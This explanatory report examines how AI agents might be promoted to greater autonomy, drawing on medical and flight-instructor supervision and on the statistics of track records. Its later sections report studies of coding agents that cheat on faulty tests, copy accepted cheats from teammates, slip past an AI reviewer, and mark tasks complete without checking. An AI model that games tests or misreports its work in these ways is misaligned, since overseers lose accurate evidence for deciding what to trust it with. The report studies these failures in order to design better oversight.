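Medicine, unlike aviation, has randomized trials of closer supervision. *Effect of Increased Inpatient Attending Physician Supervision on Medical Errors, Patient Safety, and Resident Education* (Finn et al., 2018) reports one from a large teaching hospital in Boston. Twenty-two senior doctors each worked under two arrangements, in random order. In the usual one, they saw new patients with the trainees, who then did their daily rounds of existing patients without them. In the other, the senior doctors joined those rounds as well.

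The trial covered 1,259 hospital stays. There were 91.1 medical errors per 1,000 patient-days with closer supervision, compared with 107.6 under the usual arrangement. That is a 15% reduction, but the results were compatible with anything from a 36% reduction to a 9% increase, so the trial couldn't establish that closer supervision helped. The most junior doctors spoke less on rounds when the senior doctor was there, and felt less independent.

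In *A Randomized Trial of Nighttime Physician Staffing in an Intensive Care Unit* (Kerlin and colleagues, 2013), trainees in a Philadelphia hospital worked some weeks with a specialist present all night and others with one available by telephone. Among 1,598 patients, the specialist's presence also made no clear difference to how long they stayed in intensive care or how many died.

Both trials tested extra supervision for trainees who could already call on senior doctors, and those doctors saw the patients during the day, so the results don't support letting beginners work alone. They do suggest that more supervision isn't automatically better, especially when it takes decisions away from someone who is supposed to be learning to make them. Canada's practice of leaving a Class 4 instructor alone for most lessons is at least consistent with this. The trials were too short to show whether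 the trainees became better or worse doctors.

### Trust given task by task

A Canadian instructor leaves supervision for the whole job at once. Medical schools and hospitals increasingly make the decision separately for each task. Ten Cate (2005) proposed the idea in *Entrustability of professional activities and competency-based training*. An "entrustable professional activity" is a piece of work that a supervisor can hand over once the trainee is ready, such as admitting a patient or performing a particular procedure. In the scale that developed from this, a trainee's position on each activity is one of the following:

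1. The trainee may only observe.
2. The trainee does the work with a supervisor in the room.
3. The trainee works alone, but a supervisor is close by and checks afterwards.
4. The trainee works without supervision.
5. The trainee may supervise others.

The same person can be at level 4 for taking a medical history and level 2 for inserting a line into a large vein. On this scale, a Class 4 instructor would be near level 3 for most of the job and a Class 2 instructor at level 5. However, Canada's classes can't show that an instructor is ready to prepare students for solo flights but still starts spins too low. Rating each task separately seems more useful for an AI agent, because its ability can vary more from task to task than a person's.

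Supervisors also make smaller decisions of this kind every day, such as whether to let a trainee handle a patient alone at night. *Point-of-care assessment of medical trainee competence for independent clinical work* (Kennedy et al., 2008) examines how they decide. Supervisors considered trainees' knowledge and skill, but also whether they were conscientious, told the truth and recognized the limits of their ability. A supervisor who isn't in the room depends on the trainee to ask for help. An AI agent that rarely makes mistakes but never reports being stuck would do badly by this standard.

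There is less evidence that entrustment makes patients safer. Researchers have mostly studied how supervisors decide when to trust a trainee with a task and how much supervisors agree with each other. A hospital that trusts trainees task by task could still trust them too early.

### An agent that does not learn between tasks

Many AI agents run on a model that does not change while in use, so they may take in new information during a task but are no better at the work afterwards. If such an agent makes a serious mistake in 4% of refunds in its first week, it should make them at about the same rate in its tenth, provided the refunds stay similar and nobody changes the agent. A human instructor who taught for those ten weeks would probably have improved. Canada's 100 hours are justified partly as practice, but for this agent they would only measure how well it does the work.

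A company can still learn from the agent's mistakes and rewrite its instructions or train a new version, and some agents save notes from one task to the next. But each of these improvements changes the agent's configuration, so some of the company's evidence about how well the agent works no longer applies.

Reducing exposure works whether or not an agent learns. If a company requires approval for refunds above $50, it limits the damage from the first day. But the benefit lasts only as long as the restriction, and a clean record on small refunds is weak evidence of how the agent would handle large ones. The American teenagers had at least gained some experience by the time their restrictions ended, whereas an agent that doesn't learn would be no better prepared for large refunds than on its first day.

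Screening can also work for software, but the process is different. A country with thousands of instructors can promote the good ones and hold back the weak ones. Copies of one agent share the same flaws, so the company has to compare different agents or configurations, and it must be willing to reject all of them.

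## Promotion rules proposed for AI agents

Researchers, companies and the government of Singapore have published designs or guidance for giving AI agents more autonomy in stages. They disagree about what evidence should lead to a promotion and who should decide. Most designers have tested only part of their scheme or none of it. No published test appears to show whether agents promoted under such rules did better afterwards than agents that stayed under supervision.

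### Certificates for one configuration

Feng and colleagues propose autonomy certificates, which would set the highest level at which an agent may operate. An outside body would issue them. It could be a government agency, a company or a nonprofit such as METR, which evaluates AI models. The developer would give this body a private copy of the agent and an "autonomy case", an argument with evidence that the agent will operate at, say, L3 and no higher. The body would then run private evaluations and grant the certificate if the agent behaves as the case describes. Otherwise the developer would have to revise the agent or the case.

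Each certificate covers one configuration in one environment. A developer who gives the agent a tool for changing a database, or moves it from a document editor to a shared whiteboard, has to renew the certificate, though the certifying body could speed up the renewal for a minor change.

A certificate limits what an agent does without its user, but it does not prove that the agent is safe. An agent with an L3 certificate consults its user, but it can still misunderstand the answer or do the work badly. Feng and colleagues suggest that the autonomy case could be part of a wider argument that a system is safe. An agent's level can also reveal little about its risk. In their example, an L5 agent that can earn money on its own is about as risky as an L4 agent that can do so after a single click of approval.

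The certificate also doesn't depend on a track record, unlike a Class 3 rating. A developer who wants a higher level submits a new autonomy case, and the agent doesn't need a period of supervised work first.

Feng and colleagues suggest finding an agent's level with an "assisted evaluation". The agent first attempts a set of tasks alone, and counts as L5 if it reaches the required success rate. If it falls short, a standby user gives approvals, as at L4, then advice, as at L3, and so on until the agent reaches that rate. The result is the least help the agent needs. If the required rate were 90%, an agent could count as L5 while failing a tenth of its tasks, however serious the errors. Feng and colleagues present both the certificates and the evaluation as early ideas, and report no trial of either.

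*Trust Before Autonomy* (2026) proposes specific evidence requirements for agents that analyse satellite images in emergencies, using the same five levels. For one gate, the agent works through past emergencies, and evaluators compare its output with what was delivered at the time. Higher levels also require "shadow mode", in which the agent works alongside human analysts on live cases but nobody acts on its output. According to the paper, no agent has formally passed even the lowest gate. The available benchmarks don't report both how an agent does over repeated attempts and whether it declines a task when it should.

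### Promotion by correction rate

In *The Digital Apprentice* (2026), Weber and Taneja of the company Pheo base promotion on how often a person has to correct the agent. Their design is for agents that learn one professional's way of working.

The agent is promoted separately for each skill. At first it only observes. Next it writes drafts, and a supervisor reviews all of them. Then it prepares work that takes effect once a person approves it. At the top stage it works alone under monitoring. An agent could therefore schedule meetings alone while a person still reviews every draft of its advice to clients.

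To leave the observation stage, the agent needs only a person's authorisation. Later promotions depend on its correction rate over a "window", a batch of consecutive outputs for one skill:

correction rate = outputs that a person corrected ÷ all outputs in the window

If r(t) is the correction rate in window t, the agent moves up only if it meets all of these conditions:

- **Improvement:** its correction rate is lower than it was three windows earlier, so r(t) < r(t − 3).
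- **Few corrections:** r(t) is no higher than a set maximum.
- **Quality:** if the company has a validated way to score outputs, a set share of those in the window score well enough.
- **Authorisation:** a person has approved the promotion, and the system has recorded it.

Because of the improvement condition, an agent that never needs correction can't be promoted. Suppose a window is 50 customer emails and the maximum correction rate is 4%. Agent A needs 10, 6, 3 and then 2 corrections in four successive windows. Its rate has fallen from 20% to 4%, so it qualifies. Agent B needs no corrections in any window. Its rate can't fall below zero, so it never qualifies. Under this rule, a person can block Agent A's promotion but can't approve Agent B's.

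Luck can also get an agent promoted. Suppose Agent C never improves, and each of its emails has a 2% chance of needing correction. It would still qualify at about one in three checks, because the earlier window happened to be worse.

Requiring improvement makes some sense for an apprentice, who is supposed to be learning, but it is the wrong test for an agent that already does the work well. Canada requires that three of Denise's students pass, not that her later students do better than her earlier ones. Weber and Taneja could fix this by requiring only that the correction rate not rise.

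The agent automatically loses a stage if its correction rate goes above a limit or its work becomes too unlike what it has handled before. To regain the stage, it must meet all the promotion conditions again, including a new authorisation. The correction rate is a less reliable warning at the top stage, because a person who steps in only for exceptions will miss errors that a full review would catch.

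When quality falls, the design separates three possible causes: the agent got worse, the professional's methods changed, or the scoring criteria changed. The agent is restored to an earlier version and reviewed more often only if it got worse. Transport Canada makes a similar distinction when it asks whether the instructor caused a run of failed flight tests.

Weber and Taneja ran a pilot, but it tested a different part of their design and did not promote or demote any agent. It used 40 to 60 prompts per arm. One AI model wrote the outputs and another scored them, before any human check, on six qualities such as whether the advice was practical. The average score was 0.717 when the agent could only look up source material, and 0.957 after the system had organised that material into a guide to the professional's methods and style. When the topics changed, the average fell to 0.930, and a different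 way of combining drafts restored it. The paper gives no values for the window size or the limits on corrections, so a company would have to choose its own.

The person who authorises an upgrade also accepts responsibility for what the agent does next. *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026) therefore proposes that an agent should never operate at a level of autonomy for which its organisation isn't prepared to be accountable.

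### Error limits and trust scores

*HAIF* (2026), a framework for teams of people and AI, sets a maximum error rate for promotion and allows no critical errors. It doesn't require improvement, so an agent with a perfect record could still move up. There are four tiers, and the agent must complete at least three cycles of work for the first promotion, five for the second and eight for the third. Before each promotion, someone must also confirm that the team can do the checking the new tier requires. If the team can no longer do this, the agent is demoted at once, even if its work has been good. Any team member can demote it without formal approval.

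*Closing the AI agent trust gap with graduated autonomy*, published by Amazon Web Services, proposes a trust score from 0 to 100 based on an agent's last 50 actions. Accuracy makes up 25% of the score; safety, consistency and compliance make up 20% each; and efficiency makes up 15%. Every agent starts in the lowest of four tiers, however well it did in tests. An agent in the top tier, which requires a score of at least 91, has full access, and people review its actions only afterwards.

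An agent can have a high average score despite a serious weakness, because only safety has a separate minimum. Promotion to the top tier requires a score of about 96. An agent with an accuracy score of 84 and perfect marks for everything else would qualify, and could then stay in the top tier until its accuracy fell to about 64. Transport Canada avoids this problem in its flight test of instructors by using the lowest mark on any item to decide the class.

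Fifty actions can also be a very short trial, since an agent that acts every five seconds would complete them in about four minutes. AWS describes no human sign-off for promotion and reports no results. Its design does require each new version to be tested before release, and a single unauthorised action in certain tests blocks that version. But the design has no step that resets the trust score, so a new version could apparently start in the tier the old one earned.

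Microsoft's cloud networking division has more practical experience. Malik (2026), in *Autonomous Incident Resolution at Hyperscale*, describes agents that find and repair network faults. To gain autonomy, an agent must do well for a minimum period on five measures:

- how many faults it fixes correctly without help
- how long it takes
- how often its actions are wrong or unnecessary
- how often the system has to undo them
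- how often people overrule it

If it fails too often on one kind of fault, it automatically loses autonomy for that kind only.

Malik reports that the system fixed more than 90% of faults of well-understood types without human help. Fewer than 5% of cases involved an unnecessary repair, and none of those affected customers. These are the company's own figures for the whole system, so they don't show whether the promotion rule reduced supervision at the right time. Malik also doesn't publish the thresholds. Still, network repair suits this kind of rule, because software can often check whether the equipment works again.

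The share of decisions that people overrule is harder to interpret. Malik counts a low rate in the agent's favour, but IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) warns that it may mean people are approving actions without properly checking them. An examiner's verdict on a student pilot is better evidence because the examiner has to reach a judgement, whereas an agent's decision counts as not overruled even if the reviewer does nothing.

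### Evidence from outside the agent

Some designs try to stop an agent from vouching for its own work. Khan and Kumar K S (2026), in *Soei*, studied 45 sessions in which one developer used AI coding agents. They estimated that 23.4% of the episodes in which an agent changed code ended with no recorded check after the last change. Agents also marked 322 to-do items as complete after changing code, 186 of them (57.8%) with no recorded check in between. The developer may have tested some of this work by hand, which would not appear in the records.

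Khan and Kumar K S of Intel propose five levels of autonomy, from suggesting code to releasing it unattended. To hand back work without approval at each step, an agent must back every claim that a task is complete with a check or warn that the claim is unchecked. At the next level, where agents build on each other's work, at least 95% of those claims must be backed by a check. In the pilot, 42.2% were.

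Even 95% would be weaker evidence than it seems, because the prototype records whether a check ran after the last change but not whether the code passed, so a failed test counts as proof. Khan and Kumar K S list this among the first things to fix. They also haven't built the part of the system that would enforce the levels.

Their pilot also shows how hard it can be to tell who did which work. They traced files and found 24 pairs of sessions in which one used work from the other. A simpler method, which links sessions less than ten minutes apart, found only six of these pairs. The typical gap between paired sessions was more than a week. Canada deals with the same problem by requiring an instructor to have taught at least half of a student's last ten dual hours.

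Evidence can also stop applying when conditions change. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* gives the example of a trading agent that did well under certain market conditions. If the market is severely disrupted, the old results are still genuine but no longer justify the same authority, even though the agent hasn't changed. The system might limit the size of the agent's trades or require a person's approval. The agent can regain authority when there is suitable evidence, but never beyond a ceiling that a person has set, and it can't alter the decisions about what evidence counts. The tests used simulated trading to check that authority shrank and recovered as designed. They don't show that the evidence predicts good trading.

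### Trust that fades

A good record may also become less relevant with time. *Progressive Trust (PT) for Agentic AI Governance Systems* (Sato, 2026) proposes scores that decrease while an agent is idle. The proposal is an individual draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards. It isn't a standard, and was due to expire on 24 November 2026.

Each agent gets five scores between 0 and 1, normally starting at 0.5. The scores measure whether the agent is confident when it should be, asks for help at the right moments, reaches its goals, avoids actions it later has to reverse, and adapts after a refusal. The system can recommend more authority only if every score is high enough, rests on at least 20 sessions and isn't falling, and if no very serious event has occurred in the past 30 days. A person must then approve the upgrade.

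Two of the scores could reward the wrong behaviour. The confidence score compares the agent's confidence with whether the rules permitted its action, not whether the action was right. An agent that confidently sends a permitted refund to the wrong customer would get a strongly positive mark. The score for asking for help drops slightly when a person approves a request in under 30 seconds, because the system treats the question as trivial. A reviewer who approves everything at a glance would lower the score of an agent that was right to ask.

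The score for reaching goals has a standard half-life of 30 days. A score of 0.9 would fall to 0.7 or lower after 30 idle days and to 0.6 or lower after 60, but never below 0.5. This is a gradual version of Canada's expiry dates. The draft's rules for scores below 0.5 conflict. One clause allows these scores to rise towards 0.5 while the agent is idle, but another forbids any rise without new evidence. The ban is more sensible, since a month without work doesn't show that a poor agent has improved.

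### Singapore's framework

IMDA advises organisations deploying agents to start with experienced users, safer tools and lower-risk systems, and to widen access gradually. It lists "autonomy adjustments" among the changes that may require a full governance review, but sets no number of tasks or error rate for promoting an agent.

Singapore's Government Technology Agency (GovTech) followed this approach with two coding assistants in October 2025. At first only its own employees could use them, on lower-risk systems and without connections to outside tool servers. Meanwhile GovTech built central monitoring and a controlled route to outside tools, and had testers attack the safeguards. It then began extending access to other agencies, with contractors to follow.

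GovTech also let users run an agent in a sandbox, a closed-off environment where it could carry out some commands without asking for approval each time, to reduce the burden on the people approving its actions. The agent gained this autonomy because the sandbox limited the harm it could do, whereas a Canadian instructor gains autonomy through a good record.

Another of the framework's examples bases autonomy on the task. Dayos, a software company, rated each type of IT request by how bad a mistake would be, whether someone could undo it and whether human review was practical. Its agent handles password resets and other low-risk requests, about 60% of the total, without an engineer. For another 30%, it proposes a fix that an engineer must approve. It doesn't handle the remaining 10%, such as security changes. A perfect record on password resets wouldn't by itself move security changes into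 a lower-risk group.

### How the proposals compare with Canada's system

The proposals are often stricter than Canada's system about changes to an agent and quicker to demote it. But they generally have weaker requirements for independent assessment of real work, which is the basis of the Class 3 upgrade.

| System | Who judges the results | Whose work counts | When approval expires | What follows poor results |
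|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canada's instructor classes | Examiners who test the students | The instructor who taught at least half of the last ten dual hours | On a fixed date, unless renewed | An inquiry into the cause and, if the instructor is responsible, observed lessons and remedial instruction |
| Autonomy certificates (Feng and colleagues) | An outside body, using tests | One configuration in one environment | When either changes | No procedure for poor results in use |
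| Digital Apprentice (Weber and Taneja) | The professional who corrects the agent, sometimes with a scoring model | The agent's work on one skill | No expiry date | Automatic demotion; the agent must qualify again |
| Trust score (AWS) | The company's software and staff | The agent's last 50 actions | No expiry date | Immediate demotion and a return to the last stable version |
| Network repair (Malik) | Checks within the same system, and engineers who overrule it | The agent's work on each kind of fault | No expiry date | Automatic demotion for that kind of fault |
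| Coding levels (Khan and Kumar K S) | Checks on the code, with hidden tests planned | Work traced through files from session to session | No fixed date; new versions repeat old tasks | Automatic demotion, not yet built |
| Progressive trust (Sato) | Permission rules, activity logs and people's decisions | All sessions under one agent identity | Scores fade when the agent is idle | A recommendation to reduce authority; a person must approve the more urgent ones |
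| Singapore's framework (IMDA) | The organisation using the agent | Each agent has its own identity | No expiry date; changes lead to review | Pausing or stopping the agent, with human review |

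## How much a record of past work proves

Canada requires Denise to have three successful students, AWS scores an agent on its last 50 actions, and Sato's draft requires at least 20 sessions. Records this short prove less than they seem to, and the rarer a failure is, the longer a record has to be to provide useful evidence about it.

### Three passes out of three

Denise's first three students could all pass their flight tests by luck, even if her teaching were poor. If each student has a probability p of passing, and one student's result doesn't affect another's, the chance that all three pass is p³. When p is 37%, that chance is about 5%, or one in 20, and it is smaller when p is lower.

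So 37% is the lower 95% confidence bound on her pass rate. If her true rate were any lower, the chance of three passes out of three would be less than one in 20. Her true rate is probably much higher, but three results alone can't rule out that more than 60% of her future students will fail. If she had recommended six students and only three had passed, which the lenient reading of the rules allows, the bound would be about 15%. With ten passes out of ten it would be 74%, and with 30 out of 30 it would be 90%.

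### How often the failure limit catches weak instructors

Transport Canada looks into an instructor's record after more than three failures among their last ten candidates. We can calculate how often that happens in the same way.

| Instructor's true failure rate | Chance of more than three failures in ten |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1% |
| 20% | 12% |
| 30% | 35% |
| 40% | 62% |
| 50% | 83% |

Ten results are too few for any limit on failures to reliably separate an instructor who fails 40% of the time from one who fails 20% of the time. With a limit of three failures, the weaker instructor has a better than one in three chance of staying within it, and the better one exceeds it about one time in eight. A limit of two would catch the weaker instructor 83% of the time, but it would also catch the better one 32% of the time.

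The rolling count helps because it raises the weaker instructor's chance of exceeding the limit at some point over 30 students to at least 94%. It also raises the better instructor's chance, to at least 32%, but a false alarm does little harm here because it only leads to an inquiry into the cause. A company that automatically demoted AI agents on the same evidence would wrongly demote them much more often than one that inquired first.

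The second check is weaker. If remedial instruction made no difference and the failure rate stayed at 40%, there would be only a 32% chance that more than two of the instructor's next five students would fail, which is the result that can lead to a flight test.

### Why so little evidence can be enough for a person

Denise has earned a commercial licence and passed a written exam and a flight test for instructors before her first student takes a test. Three passes by her students add to this evidence, and how much they prove depends on how good new instructors usually are.

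Suppose that 90 of every 100 new instructors are good and 85% of their students pass, while the other ten are weak and 40% of their students pass. About 55 of the good instructors would see their first three students pass, but fewer than one of the weak ones would. Only about 1% of the instructors with three straight passes would therefore be weak. If half of all new instructors were weak, that figure would be about 9%. How much three passes prove therefore depends on how well the earlier licences and examinations screened out weak candidates.

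People also share abilities that nobody needs to test. An instructor who can explain a steep turn to three students can almost certainly explain it to a fourth who asks the question in different words. Software gives less of this assurance. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) point out in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that a small change in a program's input can cause a large change in its output. Engineers can test a bridge with a heavier load than normal traffic and conclude that it will carry the traffic. Software often has no equivalent test, because it usually fails on specific, unobvious combinations of events. An AI agent might handle a hundred refunds correctly and fail on the next because of an odd phrase in the customer's email.

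### The rule of three

For an agent, a company usually wants to know the highest failure rate that is compatible with a clean record. If the agent fails each task with probability p, the chance of n tasks without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The bound is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is very close to −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p. So:

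p ≈ 3 ÷ n

This is the rule of three. It is too rough for very short records, so the table uses the exact formula.

| Tasks, none of them a failure | Highest failure rate compatible with the record |
|---|---|
| 3, as for Canada's flight test passes | 63% |
| 20, Sato's minimum number of sessions | 14% |
| 50, the actions in AWS's trust score | 5.8% |
| 250, Utah's threshold for AI prescribing | 1.2% |
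| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 30,000 | 0.01%, or 1 in 10,000 |

Denise needs months to prepare three students, while a busy agent might complete 30,000 refunds in a few days. But n counts only the tasks that someone has checked, and checking 30,000 refunds at two minutes each takes 1,000 hours. The company could check a random sample of 3,000 instead, but finding no failures would only show a failure rate below about 0.1%. If the checkers notice only half of all failures, every bound in the table roughly doubles.

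One failure in 250 tasks raises the bound from 1.2% to 1.9%. Earlier failures belong in the record unless the company has good evidence that it fixed their cause. Suppose the company instead restarts the count after each failure and ends supervision at the first clean run of 250. An agent that fails 2% of the time has less than a 1% chance of completing its first 250 tasks without a failure, but with restarts it will achieve a clean run after about 7,800 tasks on average, which takes eight days at 1,000 tasks a day.

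### Showing that failures are extremely rare

Engineers ran into these limits long before there were AI agents. In their 1993 paper *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, NASA researchers Butler and Finelli considered a system with a one in a billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. It would run for about ten billion hours on average before failing, so testers with one copy would wait more than a million years to see a failure. Even with 10,000 copies running at once, they would wait 114 years, and one failure would give only a rough estimate of the failure rate.

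Repairing faults as they appear doesn't shorten the wait enough. In one program that Butler and Finelli examined, the chance of failure per input fell from 98% after the first repair to less than 0.1% after the sixth. If that trend continued, programmers would have to remove 23 faults to reach the target, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

Common faults show up first, so each later fault takes longer to find, and removing it improves the software less. Littlewood and Strigini report that one command and control system's average time between failures rose less than fourfold while its total testing time rose nearly twelvefold. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. A company that corrects an agent's mistakes one by one can expect a similar pattern, with quick progress at first and then many rare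 problems that take a long time to find.

In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock calculated how far self-driving cars would have to drive to show that they are as safe as human drivers. American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that its cars were at least that safe, a company would need 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about 12.5 years to drive that far. Estimating the cars' death rate to within 20% would take about 8.8 billion miles and 96 deaths.

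Less serious failures are more common, so they are easier to measure. Human drivers have 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, so about four million miles without an injury would be enough to show a rate no higher than theirs. These figures also depend on the confidence level, and Kalra and Paddock note that the car industry sometimes uses 50% for components. At that level, the 3 in the rule of three becomes 0.7. A company could then take 250 tasks without a failure as apparent evidence of a failure rate below 0.3%, but it would be accepting a much higher risk of being wrong.

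Butler and Finelli do accept that testers can measure very high reliability in a system that rarely has to respond, if they can run its tests much faster than real time. In their example, testing takes 16 days for a system that receives one input a month, with each input taking a tenth of a second to test. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that engineers can quantify reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all, and that they may miss chances to reduce risk if they only follow a standard.

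By 2011, faster computers had made much longer simulated tests practical. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, still thought their earlier conclusion was right, because longer tests left other sources of doubt. After a million simulated tasks, the main worry is whether the simulation is realistic and whether the program that marks the answers is correct. They also denied setting one numerical limit for all software, since how much anyone can show depends on the system and the evidence about it.

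### Adding evidence from before the trial

Bayesian statistics can combine a track record with what people knew beforehand. It starts with a probability for each possible failure rate, then adjusts those probabilities based on the results.

Littlewood and Strigini first consider an observer with no prior knowledge. After a period without failures, this observer should give only even odds that the system will run equally long again without one. For this observer, an agent with 250 clean tasks would have a 50% chance of completing the next 250 without a failure. If the company let it do the next 10,000 tasks alone, the chance of no failure would be about 2%.

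Prior evidence improves these odds, but it has to be strong. Littlewood and Strigini describe engineers who want a system that will probably run for a million hours without failing, but who can test it for only a thousand. A clean test makes almost no difference, so they essentially have to believe in the million hours before they begin. A developer's good reputation isn't enough to justify that belief. If five similar products have all met their target, and nothing else is known, the probability that the sixth will too is six in seven.

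According to their later article, careful design and mathematical proofs are mainly evidence that a program has no faults at all. The article calls the chance of this the "probability of perfection". It is hard to believe that an AI agent that answers open-ended requests has no faults, but a short program that blocks any payment above $50, whatever the agent asks for, could plausibly have none.

Suppose engineers think there is a 50% chance that the blocking program is perfect, and that a faulty version would let through one in 1,000 oversized payments. After the program has blocked 3,000 in a row, the probability that it is perfect rises to about 95%. But this result depends heavily on the assumed failure rate. If a faulty version would let through only one in 100,000, the same test would raise the probability to just 51%, because a faulty version would almost always pass too.

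Another solution is to need less reliability. Littlewood and Strigini describe British nuclear guidelines of the time, under which nobody could assume that safety-critical software failed less often than once in 10,000 demands. A plant that needed more safety than that had to get it from separate equipment. Similarly, a company that limits its agent's payments doesn't have to prove that the agent will almost never attempt a disastrous one.

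### When future tasks are different

All these calculations assume that future tasks will be like past ones. Suppose 240 of an agent's first 250 refunds are simple and ten involve a dispute. The agent fails 0.1% of the simple ones and 10% of the disputes. It has a 27% chance of completing all 250 without a failure, and that record would suggest a failure rate below 1.2%. Its actual rate on this mix of tasks is about 0.5%, so the bound is correct.

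The company is encouraged by the record and sends the agent more disputes, until they make up 40% of its work. The agent's failure rate rises to about 4%, although the agent hasn't changed. The company could have noticed the problem by counting disputes separately, since ten disputes without a failure are compatible with a failure rate of up to 26%.

Littlewood and Strigini point out that a program's reliability can only be stated for a particular environment. The same operating system can be dependable at one site and troublesome at another, and when they wrote, engineers had no way to predict its reliability at one site from its reliability at another. An agent's environment includes its customers, its tools and the people or agents it works with. Moving the agent from supervised to unsupervised work also changes its environment, because nobody blocks its bad proposals any more.

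### When failures come in groups

The calculations also assume that one failure doesn't make another more likely. Suppose an agent processes 10,000 refunds in batches of 100, using one copy of the refund policy for each batch. If a copy is out of date, many refunds in that batch will be wrong. The 10,000 results then provide less evidence about the agent's reliability than 10,000 independent results would.

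Statisticians measure this with a correlation. At 0, the tasks in a batch are unrelated. At 1, they all succeed or all fail, so a batch tells the company no more than a single task. For batches of m tasks with correlation r, the record is worth roughly this many independent tasks:

effective number = total number ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × r)

With batches of 100 tasks and a correlation of only 0.1 between outcomes in the same batch, the divisor is 1 + 99 × 0.1 = 10.9, so 10,000 tasks count as about 917 independent ones. If none of the 10,000 failed, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 0.33%, instead of the 0.03% it would be if all the tasks were independent.

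The company can't tell from a clean record how strongly failures are correlated, because without any failures it can't see whether they come in groups. It has to estimate the correlation from other evidence, such as what the tasks have in common. It can also spread its checks over many days, customers and types of request instead of checking one long batch.

Using a second agent as a checker doesn't remove the problem. Engineers have had separate teams write versions of the same program so that one version can catch another's mistakes. Littlewood and Strigini report that this made systems more reliable, but much less so than if the versions had failed independently. Some inputs are harder than others, so when one version fails, the input is probably a difficult one and the other versions are more likely to fail on it too.

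### Cheating that spreads between agents

One agent's failure can also cause another's. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, counting each working session as an agent. The agents had to solve programming problems in which one test was faulty, so that every correct solution failed it. Their instructions were not to write code to get around the tests and to report any task they couldn't complete, so an agent that passed the faulty test had cheated.

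Of the agents working alone, 7% cheated. In other experiments, agents could open a shared record of their teammates' code, which showed whether an automatic check had accepted or rejected each submission. With the same model and the same rule against cheating, 4% cheated when the record contained only honest work, and 94% cheated when it contained an accepted cheat.

An agent's record of working alone may therefore be weak evidence of how it will behave in a team. A team's long, clean record also wouldn't show what happens after the first cheat, since cheating that was rare before can quickly become normal.

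The automatic check would also have made the agents' track records misleading. It judged code only by whether it passed the tests, so it accepted cheating solutions and rejected correct ones. A company that promoted agents by their acceptance rate would have promoted the agents that cheated.

Better checking only partly helped. In one experiment, an AI reviewer approved one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw the cheat in the record also cheated. Adding a line that an audit had reversed the acceptance cut copying from 96% to 68%. Warnings from honest agents worked better if they came before the system had accepted a cheat. In teams where one member's cheat carried no label, 61 of 80 agents cheated without a warning, compared with 12 after one warning and 2 after two warnings.

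Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, each able to see the work of six neighbours, and planted one cheater in each network. When honest agents stayed silent, the share of agents that cheated grew from 11% to 30% over three rounds. Across all the networks, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

The spread did not carry over to a second problem, where all 3,055 agents in these networks followed the rule. In a separate experiment, though, agents that had seen an accepted cheat were more likely to cheat on a new problem in the same conversation (70% versus 32%). The difference mostly disappeared when a new agent took over with only the first one's notes. Models also differed. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied a cheat, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted one.

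The percentages show that a company can't assume failures in a team of agents are independent. They don't predict how often agents cheat in ordinary work, because most of the experiments used a single OpenAI model, all used programming problems with a faulty test, and Vaid usually planted the first cheat.

### Rare, severe harm

A success rate treats all failures alike. Suppose an agent makes a $20 mistake in 1% of refunds and sends $1 million to a fraudster in one of every 50,000. The small mistakes cost an average of 20 cents per refund, and the large ones cost an average of $20 per refund. But a record of 10,000 refunds has an 82% chance of containing no million-dollar mistake, so the company would probably conclude that errors cost it about 20 cents per refund.

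Agents may also need a much lower failure rate than people to keep the total harm acceptable, because they can perform far more tasks. Most instructors who made a fatal mistake once in 10,000 lessons on average would go years without an accident. A company whose agents failed at the same rate over 100,000 tasks a day would have about ten failures a day.

Companies can learn something from events that are milder and more frequent than severe failures, such as attempted payments that a limit blocked. This is like using crashes to judge the safety of self-driving cars when deaths are too rare to count. The method works only if mild and severe events have similar causes. For example, a car might avoid most minor collisions and still fail to recognize a pedestrian at night.

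### How aviation treats software's past service

Under DO-178C, the main standard for aircraft software, a manufacturer can use software's track record, called "product service history", to meet some requirements in place of the usual evidence. This might help with software originally developed for another industry. Ferrell and Ferrell's *Software Service History Handbook* gives guidance on the practice under the previous version of the standard. Mutuel, Bayle and Aime (2016) updated that guidance in *Final Report for Software Service History and Airborne Electronic Hardware Service Experience*, which they wrote for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), though their findings are not FAA policy.

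The standard sets no number of hours. The manufacturer and the authority agree case by case on what is enough. Mutuel and colleagues propose a series of questions to decide whether past service is relevant:

- **Configuration:** Is this the same product, and if its part number has changed, what else changed with it?
- **Connections:** Does it exchange the same kinds of data with other equipment, at the same rate and within the same range of values?
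- **Use:** Will the new aircraft use the same functions and operating modes?
- **Reporting:** Did users report problems fully enough for the manufacturer to identify and classify each failure?
- **Risk:** How complex and how new is the product, and how serious would a fault be?

An unfavourable answer can disqualify the history, however many hours it covers. A common problem is that airlines often send failure data in monthly batches, without the exact time of each failure. Mutuel and colleagues found that most paths through their questions end with the manufacturer discarding the history. The main exception is level D, for software whose failure would have only minor effects. They also propose a simpler method that treats the product as a sealed box and sets a minimum period of service for each level of safety, but the authorities would have to change their guidance before anyone could use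 it.

An AI agent's record would often fail on the same questions. Giving a refund agent a new payment tool changes its connections, opening the service to business customers changes its use, and a new model version changes its configuration. If customers rarely notice wrong refunds, the reporting wasn't good enough. Denise isn't asked these questions when she changes jobs. She can take her Class 3 rating to another flight school, with different students and a different chief instructor, and teach there without a supervisor from the first day.

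## What tests before release can show

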